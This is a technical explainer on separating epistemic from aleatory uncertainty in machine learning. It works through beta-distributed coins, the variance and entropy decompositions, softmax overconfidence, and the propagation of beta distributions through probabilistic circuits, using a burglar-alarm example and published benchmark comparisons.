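# Separating Epistemic from Aleatory Uncertainty in Probabilistic Circuits and Neural Classifiers

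## Two kinds of uncertainty and the models that express them

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that attaches to a prediction some measure of how far to rely on it. Most researchers in the field divide that uncertainty in two. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and it remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the true probabilities are, so more data or a better model could reduce it. (Many papers spell "aleatory" as "aleatoric".)

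*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the idea of splitting total uncertainty into epistemic and aleatory parts to work on modelling by Hora in 1996 and by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in 2009. Machine-learning researchers took up the terms between about 2014 and 2017.

The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies, yet a diagnostic model may report the same 50 percent in both cases. If two diseases look alike on a scan, training the model on a thousand more scans of the same kind will help little, and the hospital would do better to order a different test. If the training set included only three patients with the rarer disease, the model needs more scans.

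Neural classifiers are networks that turn an input, such as an image, into a probability for each class. Probabilistic circuits are graphs of sums, products and simple distributions that compute a joint probability exactly. In their ordinary form, neither separates epistemic from aleatory uncertainty.

### Two coins at one half

Suppose one coin has never been flipped and another has landed heads in 49 of 98 flips. A sensible forecaster would put the chance of heads on the next flip at 0.5 for both.

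To see what differs, write q for a coin's true chance of heads and describe what the forecaster believes about q with a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 whose density is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1−q)^(b−1). Beta(1, 1) is flat: every value of q is equally plausible. Each head adds one to a and each tail adds one to b, so the untested coin stays at Beta(1, 1) while the tested coin reaches Beta(50, 50). The mean and variance are

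p = a / (a + b)

Var(q) = p(1 − p) / (a + b + 1)

Both means are 0.5. The variance is 0.083 for the untested coin and 0.0025 for the tested one, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.05. The tested coin's q therefore very probably lies between 0.4 and 0.6, while the untested coin's q could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. In *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) associate the mean of such a distribution with aleatory uncertainty and its variance with epistemic uncertainty.

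A distribution over the possible values of a probability is called a second-order distribution. When it expresses what remains plausible after seeing the data, it is a posterior. The forecast of 0.5 is the average of q over the posterior, so it doesn't include the variance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) describe the extreme case in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, where complete ignorance about a coin and complete certainty that it is fair both give a forecast of exactly one half. They also give the example of guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

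One probability for one flip therefore cannot express both kinds of uncertainty, but probabilities for two flips can. The chance of two heads in a row is the average of q², which equals p² + Var(q). This is 0.333 for the untested coin, 0.2525 for the tested coin, and 0.25 for a coin known to be fair. Equivalently, seeing one head raises the forecast of heads on the next flip from 0.5 to 0.67 for the untested coin, but only to 0.505 for the tested coin.

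*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses a more extreme pair of coins to show that the difference affects decisions. One coin is fair. The other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. The forecast for a single flip is 50:50 for both coins, so it gives no reason to prefer either. But someone who wants as many heads as possible over ten flips should flip the mystery coin first, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair coin. This gives 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 from using only the fair coin.

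The same team then looked for this gap in trained networks. They generated synthetic two-class problems, so they knew the true probabilities, and tuned seven kinds of neural model on them. Accuracy barely varied, from 0.790 to 0.796. The loss, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones (lower is better), also varied little on single labels, from 0.122 to 0.130. On ten labels predicted jointly, it ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. Models that perform almost equally on single labels can therefore differ considerably in how well they represent what the data left uncertain.

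Distinguishing epistemic from aleatory uncertainty is useful when the decision-maker can abstain, wait or gather data. Someone who must act once, immediately, on a single prediction needs only the averaged probability, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note Bayesians often argue.

### Splitting the total

In practice, most methods use one of two formulas to separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) presents both, one based on variance and the other on entropy.

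The variance version is the law of total variance. Code heads as 1 and tails as 0. If q were known, the outcome would have variance q(1 − q). With q uncertain and p its mean,

p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

where E stands for the average over the posterior. The proof takes one line: E[q(1 − q)] is p − E[q²], and E[q²] is p² + Var(q). The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The average of q(1 − q) is the noise that would remain, on average, after someone revealed q, so it is the aleatory part. Var(q) is the epistemic part. Both coins have a total of 0.25. For the untested coin it splits into 0.167 aleatory and 0.083 epistemic, and for the tested coin into 0.2475 and 0.0025.

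Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, in bits when the logarithm has base 2:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. With more than two classes, the formula gains one term per class. The decomposition is

predictive entropy = average entropy + mutual information

Predictive entropy, the entropy of the prediction averaged over plausible models, measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models' predictions measures the aleatory part. The difference between the two, the mutual information, measures the epistemic part. It is never negative, because averaging predictions cannot bring the entropy below that average. It equals the average number of bits by which learning the right model would reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

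Two models are enough to work it through. One predicts 0.9 for the positive class and the other 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47

so the aleatory part is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53. If both models instead predict 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but each model alone also has 1 bit, which leaves nothing over: all of it is aleatory. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare the two situations to consulting several doctors. In one, every doctor says the case is too unclear to diagnose. In the other, the doctors give firm diagnoses that contradict each other.

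All the cases so far have a mean of 0.5, a total variance of 0.25 and a total entropy of 1 bit. They differ only in how much of the total uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatory.

| What is plausible for q | Aleatory variance | Epistemic variance | Aleatory bits | Epistemic bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), untested coin | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Beta(50, 50), tested coin | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
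| Two models: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two models: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two models: 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The two formulas agree on the order of the rows but disagree on the shares. For the models at 0.9 and 0.1, the epistemic share is 64 percent by variance and 53 percent by entropy, so a claim that half of the uncertainty is epistemic means little unless the writer names the measure. The measures are closely related when the plausible values of q are close together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) expands the entropy to second order around the mean prediction and shows that, in this case, the mutual information is roughly half the sum, over classes, of each class's variance divided by its mean probability (in natural units; dividing by 0.693 gives bits). For the tested coin, this gives 0.0071 bits against an exact 0.0072. For the untested coin,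 it gives 0.24 bits against 0.28, because a flat belief spreads the plausible values of q widely.

Both measures are highest when the models completely contradict each other, as in the bottom row, rather than when belief is uniform, as with the untested coin. This is one reason critics object to using mutual information as a measure of ignorance.

Either formula can only divide the spread it is given, and some kinds of ignorance never enter that spread. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, list four sources of epistemic uncertainty: randomness in training, randomness in which data were collected, a model family too narrow to contain the truth, and use of the model outside the conditions of its training. How much the term "epistemic" should cover is disputed. Retraining a network from several random starts exposes the randomness in training, but it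 may reveal nothing about a narrow family, because every retrained network shares the same limitation. Heiss and colleagues give the example of linear models fitted to a strongly non-linear problem. The models agree with each other and treat whatever they cannot fit as noise, so the formula counts modelling error as aleatory. Heiss and colleagues add that the problem fades if the models are flexible enough.

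### "Irreducible" depends on what the model gets to see

Aleatory uncertainty, often defined as irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that uses only a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Houses with the same price and area often differ in whether they sell in that time, and more sales records won't change that. Adding location as an input explains much of the difference, which reduces the aleatory uncertainty.

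Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap along one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. The second feature reduces aleatory uncertainty, but it raises epistemic uncertainty because fitting a model in the larger space is harder and takes more data. More generally, adding rows to a dataset reduces epistemic uncertainty, while adding columns reduces aleatory uncertainty and usually raises epistemic uncertainty. Columns reduce aleatory uncertainty only on average, however. In a counterexample from Heiss and colleagues, a 1,000-square-foot apartment listed at 10 million dollars looks almost certain not to sell, but learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the odds towards even and so raises aleatory uncertainty.

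Data on coin flips, the standard example of pure chance, show the exchange. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, recorded 350,757 flips by 48 people. With the starting side chosen at random, heads came up with probability 0.500. But coins landed on the side they started from with probability 0.508, close to what a physical model of wobbling coins had predicted. An observer who notes the starting side can therefore predict the result slightly better than 50:50, which lowers the entropy per flip by about 0.0002 bits.

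Noting who flips the coin improves prediction more. Same-side rates ranged from 0.487 for one person to 0.601 for another, and at 0.601 the entropy falls to 0.97 bits. But the observer now has to estimate 48 personal biases instead of a single number, so a little of what was noise is now uncertainty about parameters. Even after 1,600 flips, the 95 percent interval for the person at 0.487 ran from 0.463 to 0.512, too wide to show whether that person's rate is above or below one half. The bias also shrank as people flipped more coins, so the observer has to estimate a quantity that changes.

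A coin flip obeys Newtonian mechanics, so someone with perfect measurements of the launch could in principle predict it. Haußmann and colleagues say the same of a die, but note that in standard quantum mechanics the timing of a radioactive decay is random as a matter of physical law, and no richer model can remove that randomness. Most of what a classifier treats as noise is, like the roll of a die, predictable in principle.

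Whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic can depend on what an analyst treats as a row and what as a column. In hospital records, one analyst may count each patient as an observation and each hourly reading as a feature of that patient, while another may count every reading as an observation. Heiss and colleagues point out that uncertainty which more frequent readings would remove is aleatory for the first analyst and epistemic for the second. The labels are still usable as long as everyone comparing two estimates assumes the same inputs and the same unit of observation.

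### What a softmax output leaves out

A neural classifier computes one raw score per class, known as a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score for class k, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes. Scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts the network's weights to give the training labels high probability. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes this as estimating only the distribution of the label given the input.

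The result is a first-order distribution, a single set of class probabilities with no spread around it. An output of 0.5 may come from an inherently ambiguous input or from one unlike anything in the training data, and the number alone doesn't show which. A forecaster who says "one half" for both coins and has lost the record of the flips is in the same position. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a drawing for which a network gives two classes equal probability.

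Far from the training data, the softmax output is often worse than 0.5 because it is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a network has one input, x, its training examples all lay between −3 and 3, and the fitted difference between the two class scores is x. At x = 2, within the range of the data, the softmax gives one class a probability of 0.88. At x = 10, where there was no data, it gives that class 0.99995. Real networks behave similarly. Heiss and colleagues explain that networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero) extend their scores almost linearly beyond the training data. The gaps between scores grow with distance, and the softmax output typically drifts towards certainty.

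Temperature scaling, the standard fix, does not correct this fault. It divides all scores by one constant, chosen so that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies on held-out data. With a constant of 2, the output falls to 0.73 at x = 2 and to 0.993 at x = 10. The network is less confident at both inputs, but it is still more confident at x = 10, which is far from the training data.

High confidence far from the training data can be correct. If x is the temperature of an electronic component and the classes are "works" and "fails", a reading well above any in the training set makes failure more certain, so the score for "fails" should keep rising. This confidence is justified only if the trend continues beyond the training data, which the data cannot establish. The softmax output does not show that it depends on this assumption.

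A single confident error does not prove much either. To illustrate confident failure, Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two test photographs that an image network misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83 percent confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88 percent. But a perfectly calibrated classifier, one whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, would still be wrong on 17 percent of the predictions it makes with 83 percent confidence. The argument from unfamiliar inputs is stronger, because no observed frequencies support the classifier's confidence on them.

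### A probabilistic circuit, worked by hand

A probabilistic circuit represents the joint distribution of all the variables, both inputs and labels. The term covers several older kinds of model, including arithmetic circuits and sum-product networks. A circuit has three kinds of node. Leaf nodes are simple distributions over one or a few variables, product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages of their inputs, using nonnegative weights that by convention add up to 1.

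Cerutti and colleagues use a small burglary story as their running example. On a given night there is a burglary with probability 0.1 and, independently, an earthquake with probability 0.2. Either one sets off an alarm. If the alarm sounds, a neighbour, John, hears it with probability 0.7 and calls. As a circuit over burglary (B), earthquake (E) and call (C), the story becomes

root = 0.1 × B₁ × E(0.2) × C(0.7) + 0.9 × B₀ × inner

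inner = 0.2 × E₁ × C(0.7) + 0.8 × E₀ × C₀

B₁ is a leaf that equals 1 if there is a burglary and 0 otherwise, and B₀ is the reverse. E₁, E₀ and C₀ work the same way for earthquakes and calls. The leaf E(0.2) assigns probability 0.2 to an earthquake and 0.8 to no earthquake, and C(0.7) assigns 0.7 to a call and 0.3 to no call. For a night with a burglary, no earthquake and a call, the root's value is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056.

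How likely is a call, whatever else happened? The direct method adds up every combination of burglary and earthquake, and with a hundred yes-or-no variables there would be more combinations than any computer could visit. The circuit needs one pass. Replace every leaf of an unobserved variable by 1, which is what its probabilities add up to, and evaluate as usual:

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.196

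This kind of result, the probability of some variables with the others summed out, is called a marginal. Two structural rules make the shortcut exact.

Smoothness requires all inputs of a sum to cover the same variables. In the example, both branches of the root cover B, E and C. Without the leaf E(0.2), the burglary branch would count twice, once for nights with an earthquake and once for nights without, so the probabilities of all possible nights would add up to 1.1.

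Decomposability requires the inputs of a product to share no variables. Summing over C then affects only one factor, so the sum can move down through the product to a leaf. If a product contained C(0.7) twice, each factor would sum to 1, but their product would sum to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so summing the factors separately would wrongly give 1.

Conditional probabilities are ratios of marginals, so the circuit computes them exactly too. The probability of a burglary together with a call is 0.07 and the probability of a call is 0.196, so the probability of a burglary given a call is 0.07 / 0.196 = 0.36. If an earthquake is then reported, the probability of a burglary falls to 0.014 / 0.14 = 0.1, its value before the call, because the earthquake accounts for the call. A neural classifier trained to predict burglaries from calls and earthquakes could also give this 0.1, but it could not predict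 earthquakes from calls, and its user would have to guess any missing input. The circuit handles all these queries without retraining, in time proportional to the number of its edges.

A further rule, determinism, requires that at most one input of each sum be above zero for any complete set of values. The burglary circuit satisfies it because each night either has a burglary or does not. Determinism makes it easy to find the single most probable explanation, because we can keep the larger branch at each sum instead of adding the branches. Given a call, the burglary branch has a value of at most 0.056 and the other branch has 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126, so the most probable explanation is an earthquake and no burglary. In circuits compiled from logical formulas, such as those of Cerutti and colleagues, determinism also prevents double counting. Adding the probabilities of burglary and earthquake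 gives 0.3 for the alarm, but this counts nights with both twice, and the correct probability is 0.28.

These rules limit what a compact circuit can express. Peharz notes that circuits can approximate any density, but that for some distributions the circuit would be too large to build. He reports that circuits have often been competitive with less restricted models.

The variance of a sum node in a circuit follows the same law as the coins. The outcome "John calls" has variance 0.196 × 0.804 = 0.158. Of this, 0.129 is the average variance within the two branches, and 0.028 comes from the difference between a call rate of 0.7 on burglary nights and 0.14 on other nights. The 0.028 is aleatory, even though the formula looks identical to the one for epistemic uncertainty, because every probability in this circuit is known and burglaries are part of what varies from night to night. The spread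 between branches measures epistemic uncertainty only when the branches are competing accounts of the world, one of which is right.

An ordinary circuit does not represent epistemic uncertainty. Exact inference means that the answer follows from the parameters without approximation, but the parameters may still be wrong. Peharz, an advocate of circuits, uses the old phrase "garbage in, garbage out" for inference in a model that departs too far from reality. If the true chance of a burglary is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the probability of a burglary given a call is 0.21. If it is 0.2, the probability is 0.56. A circuit returns each of these figures with the same precision. As with the two coins, the weight of 0.1 could rest on one burglary in ten nights or on a hundred in a thousand, and the circuit does not record which.

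ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* points out that training a probabilistic circuit usually fits the joint distribution of all variables, while users mostly want conditionals, such as the probability of a label given the inputs. A good fit to the joint does not guarantee calibrated conditionals, even if the circuit computes them exactly.

### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

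Researchers have no ground truth for the epistemic uncertainty of a photograph, so they mostly judge estimates by how useful they are in practical tasks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists selective prediction and the detection of unfamiliar inputs among the standard uses of the entropy decomposition.

An out-of-distribution input, such as a picture of a shoe given to a network trained on handwritten digits, comes from a different distribution than the training data. Epistemic uncertainty should be high for such inputs. Haußmann and colleagues warn that whether the estimate rises depends on the method, since most methods assume that new data resemble the training data.

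Scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs nearly always overlap. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows this for a network trained on digits and tested on clothing, where some digits receive high entropy and some garments very low entropy. The usual summary of this overlap is the AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution input receives a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three digits score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two garments score 0.5 and 0.9, the garment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't change if every score is doubled, so a high value is no evidence that the scores are the right size.

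Selective prediction lets a model abstain on its most uncertain inputs and scores it on the rest. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors on 100 inputs. If it abstains on the 20 most uncertain inputs and these include 8 of the errors, 2 errors remain in 80 answers, and the error rate falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. Abstaining at random would leave the rate near 10 percent. Errors come from noise as well as ignorance, so a purely epistemic score can do badly on this test. A model using such a score would predict every flip of a well-tested fair coin and be wrong about half the time.

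## Beta distributions on the leaves of a circuit

Cerutti and colleagues put a beta distribution instead of a single number on each uncertain leaf of a circuit, to record how much data supports each probability. Their algorithm calculates how the spread at the leaves affects the answer to a query, such as the probability of a burglary given that John has called. The answer is also a beta distribution, and its variance measures the epistemic uncertainty.

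The means propagate through the circuit in the same way as ordinary probabilities. The variances are harder to compute because one leaf usually feeds several nodes, so the values of those nodes are correlated. Most of the method consists of tracking these correlations.

### Counts at the leaves

The burglar-alarm example has three uncertain leaves. Their means are the probabilities in the ordinary circuit.

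| Leaf | Distribution | Mean | Variance | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | Beta(2, 18) | 0.1 | 0.0043 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Earthquake | Beta(2, 8) | 0.2 | 0.0145 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| John hears the alarm | Beta(3.5, 1.5) | 0.7 | 0.0350 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, the burglary leaf corresponds to 1 burglary in 18 nights and the earthquake leaf to 1 earthquake in 8 nights. The hearing leaf corresponds to 2.5 successes in 3 trials, which gives a mean of 0.7, although a real count would be a whole number.

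The last three columns come from subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain probabilities that Jøsang set out in a 2016 book. It describes what someone thinks about a proposition as an "opinion" with four parts: belief, disbelief, uncertainty and a base rate, which is the probability assumed before any evidence. With r observations in favour, s against and a prior worth two observations,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

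disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

forecast = belief + base rate × uncertainty

The base rate is 0.5 throughout the example, so the forecast for burglary is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.1. The coin that nobody has flipped has belief 0, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 1. The coin with 49 heads in 98 flips has belief 0.49, disbelief 0.49 and uncertainty 0.02.

An opinion and a beta distribution carry the same information, since the beta's parameters are r + 2 × base rate and s + 2 × (1 − base rate). Their sum is the strength of the distribution. The uncertainty in an opinion is 2 divided by the strength, so it depends only on the amount of evidence. The variance also depends on the mean. For example, a leaf with strength 20 has a variance of 0.0043 at a mean of 0.1, but 0.0119 at a mean of 0.5.

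Subjective logic also has its own rules for adding, multiplying and dividing opinions. These rules preserve the mean and then use the largest variance, to commit to as little as possible. Cerutti and colleagues took the idea of opinions from subjective logic, but their algorithm is designed to estimate both the mean and the variance accurately.

### Sums, products and shared leaves

For a sum of two nodes X and Y, the rules are exact:

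E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y]

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

For a product, the algorithm uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces the curved surface XY by the flat plane that touches it at the means:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] E[Y]

Var(XY) ≈ E[Y]² Var(X) + E[X]² Var(Y) + 2 E[X] E[Y] Cov(X, Y)

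If X and Y are independent, the mean formula is exact and the variance formula omits only the term Var(X) × Var(Y), which is small when both distributions are narrow.

Each new node also needs a covariance with every other node V, since later sums and products may combine them. For a sum X + Y, the covariance is Cov(X, V) + Cov(Y, V). For a product XY, it is approximately E[Y] Cov(X, V) + E[X] Cov(Y, V).

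The recursion starts at the leaves. If every training record lists the value of every variable, the posteriors of different variables are independent, so the only nonzero covariance is between a leaf and its complement. For example, if q is the chance of a burglary, any increase in q lowers 1 − q by the same amount, so their covariance is −Var(q).

*Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (2018), by the same team, also passed means and variances upward but treated the inputs of every operation as independent. This can give the wrong variance even in a simple case. Let h be the chance that John hears the alarm and b the chance of a burglary. Then h = h × b + h × (1 − b), so the sum on the right must have the same variance as h, which is 0.0350. Treating the two terms as independent gives 0.00245 + 0.03045 = 0.0329. Adding twice their covariance, 2 × 0.00105,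 gives the correct 0.0350.

The discrepancy is small here, but it accumulates through a large circuit. It also gives equivalent circuits, such as x(y + z) and xy + xz, different variances. Once the algorithm tracks covariances, the chain rule of calculus guarantees that equivalent circuits give the same result.

### The burglar alarm in full

Write e for the chance of an earthquake. The alarm sounds with probability b + (1 − b)e, and John calls with that probability times h. A burglary and a call occur together with probability b × h. The query is the ratio of the two:

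p(burglary | call) = bh / (h × (b + (1 − b)e))

An ordinary circuit can compute the numerator and denominator in two separate runs, with the "no burglary" leaf set to 0 in one of them, but this loses the covariance between the results. Cerutti and colleagues therefore add a "shadow" circuit, which copies only the "no burglary" leaf and the nodes that depend on it. A single pass then computes both quantities and their covariance.

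| Node | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake without burglary, (1 − b)e | 0.18 | 0.01195 |
| Alarm, b + (1 − b)e | 0.28 | 0.01452 |
| Call (denominator) | 0.196 | 0.00986 |
| Burglary and call (numerator) | 0.07 | 0.00245 |

In the alarm row, the variances of b and (1 − b)e add up to 0.0162. Their covariance is −0.00086, because more burglaries mean fewer nights on which an earthquake is the only cause. Adding twice this covariance brings the variance of the alarm probability down to 0.0145.

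The covariance between numerator and denominator is 0.00266. For a ratio N/D with means n and d, the first-order formulas are

E[N/D] ≈ n / d

Var(N/D) ≈ Var(N) / d² + n² Var(D) / d⁴ − 2n Cov(N, D) / d³

The mean is 0.07 / 0.196 = 0.357 and the variance is 0.06378 + 0.03274 − 0.04946 = 0.0471. Cerutti and colleagues print a variance of 0.0528 in both the preprint and the journal article, but their formulas give 0.0471 with these inputs, so the rest of the example uses 0.0471.

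Dropping the covariance term would roughly double the variance, from 0.0471 to 0.0965. One reason is that the chance that John hears the alarm appears in both the numerator and denominator of the query formula and cancels, so uncertainty about it doesn't affect the answer. Without the covariance term, the hearing leaf adds 0.018 to the variance. With it, the hearing leaf adds zero, and the 0.0471 consists of 0.0279 from the burglary leaf and 0.0192 from the earthquake leaf. A householder who wants a firmer answer would therefore benefit from more burglary and earthquake records, but not from testing John's hearing.

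Given that John has called, the outcome "burglary" has a variance of 0.357 × 0.643 = 0.230. The law of total variance splits this into an epistemic part of 0.047 and an aleatory part of 0.183. About a fifth of the uncertainty comes from the short records, and the rest exists because a call can follow an earthquake as well as a burglary. Without the covariance term, the epistemic share would appear to be 42 percent.

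The last step, moment matching, finds the beta distribution with the computed mean and variance. Its strength is

p(1 − p) / Var − 1 = 0.230 / 0.0471 − 1 = 3.88

which gives Beta(1.39, 2.49). As an opinion, this is belief 0.10, disbelief 0.38 and uncertainty 0.52. The burglary and earthquake leaves rest on 26 observations between them, but the answer is only as firm as if someone had directly checked about two nights on which John called.

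The algorithm also raises the strength when needed to keep both beta parameters at least 1. This floor can hide a bad variance. For example, given a variance of 0.0965, the algorithm would return Beta(1, 1.8), whose variance is 0.060.

Numerical integration over the three leaves gives a mean of 0.379 and a variance of 0.0446, so the first-order variance is about 6 percent too high. The means of 0.357 and 0.379 differ partly because they are defined differently. The 0.379 averages the conditional probability over what the old records make plausible. But tonight's call is also evidence that earthquakes may be more frequent than those records suggest, which makes burglary a less likely explanation. For a forecaster who takes this into account, 0.357 is the exact probability of a burglary.

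### When the flat approximation fails

The first-order step can fail much more seriously. If two coins have unknown chances of heads q and r, and nobody has flipped either coin, the chance that they land on different sides is q(1 − r) + r(1 − q). Its mean is 0.5 and its true standard deviation is 0.17, since the coins may be biased in the same direction or in opposite ones. But at q = r = 0.5, changing either chance alone leaves the result at 0.5. The linear approximation at that point is therefore constant, and the published formulas give a variance of zero. A user would read this as complete certainty, even though there is no data on either coin.

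For two coins with 98 balanced flips each, the formulas also give zero, but the true standard deviation is only 0.005, so the error hardly matters. The approximation is therefore least reliable when data are scarce, which is when epistemic uncertainty matters most.

Verreet, Derkinderen and colleagues (2022), in *Inference and Learning with Model Uncertainty in Probabilistic Logic Programs*, use the same formula to make a different objection. They give each coin a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1. The true distribution of the answer then has a sharp peak in the middle. Even a beta with the correct mean and variance misses this peak, because it is a smooth dome. The shape matters to a user who wants the probability that a risk exceeds some threshold, since that depends on the whole distribution.

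### Do the predicted errors match the real ones?

Cerutti and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems, where they knew the true probabilities. For each circuit, they drew 100 sets of true leaf probabilities from a uniform distribution. For each set, they simulated the training data 10 times, with 10, 50 or 100 observations. They compared each method's actual error with its predicted error. The actual error is the root mean square difference between the forecasts and the true answers, and the predicted error is the square root of the average variance that the method computed. A method that measures epistemic uncertainty well should have a predicted error close to its actual error.

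One test problem, Friends and Smokers, concerns four people. Each may smoke because of stress or because a friend who smokes influences them, and smokers may develop asthma. The evidence is that one person smokes and that a particular friend does not influence that person. The program then computes the probability that each of the other three smokes and that each of the four has asthma. Because influence spreads through shared friends, the calculation uses the same leaves repeatedly.

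| Method | 10 obs.: actual | Predicted | 50 obs.: actual | Predicted | 100 obs.: actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-aware | 0.1065 | 0.1024 | 0.0489 | 0.0491 | 0.0354 | 0.0357 |
| Independence assumed | 0.1065 | 0.1412 | 0.0489 | 0.0898 | 0.0354 | 0.0709 |
| Subjective logic | 0.1198 | 0.1060 | 0.0617 | 0.0587 | 0.0521 | 0.0487 |
| Monte Carlo, 100 samples | 0.1072 | 0.1027 | 0.0490 | 0.0489 | 0.0355 | 0.0356 |

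The covariance-aware and independence-based versions make the same actual errors, because covariances affect the spread but not the forecasts. Their predicted errors, however, differ widely. The independence-based version overstates its error by a third at 10 observations and by a factor of two at 100. More data does not fix this, because the actual error shrinks faster than the predicted error.

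Subjective logic is overconfident, even though it was designed to commit to as little as possible. Its actual errors are also larger. One possible cause is its division rule, which applies only under certain conditions. When those conditions don't hold, the implementation falls back on complete ignorance and a forecast of 0.5.

The paper also checks whether confidence intervals contain the true answer as often as they should, which for a 90 percent interval is 90 percent of the time. The covariance-aware method came very close to this at every level of confidence. The test favours the method, though, because the true probabilities were drawn from the same uniform distribution that it uses as its prior. Exact Bayesian inference would pass such a test automatically, so the experiment shows that the method's approximations do little damage on these circuits. It does not show how the intervals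 behave when the prior is wrong, for example when most of the true probabilities lie below 0.01.

### Comparison with other uncertain networks

Other researchers had already built methods for uncertain Bayesian networks, graphs in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes, or parents. Cerutti and colleagues compared three of these methods on three networks of nine yes-or-no variables. The first network was a tree, the second had one variable with two parents, and the third had one variable with three parents. The results for the tree are typical.

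| Method | 10 obs.: actual | Predicted | 100 obs.: actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-aware circuit | 0.1511 | 0.1473 | 0.0544 | 0.0572 |
| Subjective Bayesian network | 0.1511 | 0.1472 | 0.0544 | 0.0566 |
| Independence assumed | 0.1511 | 0.1864 | 0.0544 | 0.0971 |
| Dempster-Shafer belief network | 0.1542 | 0.0873 | 0.0601 | 0.0262 |
| Credal network | 0.1633 | 0.2009 | 0.0557 | 0.0766 |

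Subjective Bayesian networks pass beta distributions as messages from node to node. They work only on networks with at most one path between any two variables, where they are as accurate as the circuit. Unlike the circuit, they cannot handle Friends and Smokers, where influence can run in loops.

Dempster-Shafer belief networks can assign part of the probability to "burglary or no burglary" without dividing it between the two. They were severely overconfident. With 100 observations, their predicted error was less than half the actual error.

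Credal networks, which replace each probability with an interval, overstated their errors. The comparison is somewhat artificial because it required turning each beta into an interval running from belief to belief plus uncertainty. For the burglary leaf, this interval is 0.05 to 0.15, which contains only 56 percent of the Beta(2, 18) distribution. The predicted errors were still too large, because a credal network computes the most extreme answers its intervals allow.

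### Sampling as the alternative

Monte Carlo sampling avoids both the covariance matrix and the flat approximation. It draws a value for every leaf from its beta distribution, evaluates the circuit with those values, and repeats. It handles shared leaves correctly because each run uses the same value for a leaf wherever it appears. The drawback is random error in the estimated spread.

To measure this, Cerutti and colleagues used 10,000 samples as a reference and correlated the strengths of the resulting distributions with those from methods that need less computation. The covariance-aware method correlated almost perfectly with the reference, while sampling needed more than 200 runs to match that correlation. In their prototype, one pass with covariances was also substantially faster than running 100 samples.

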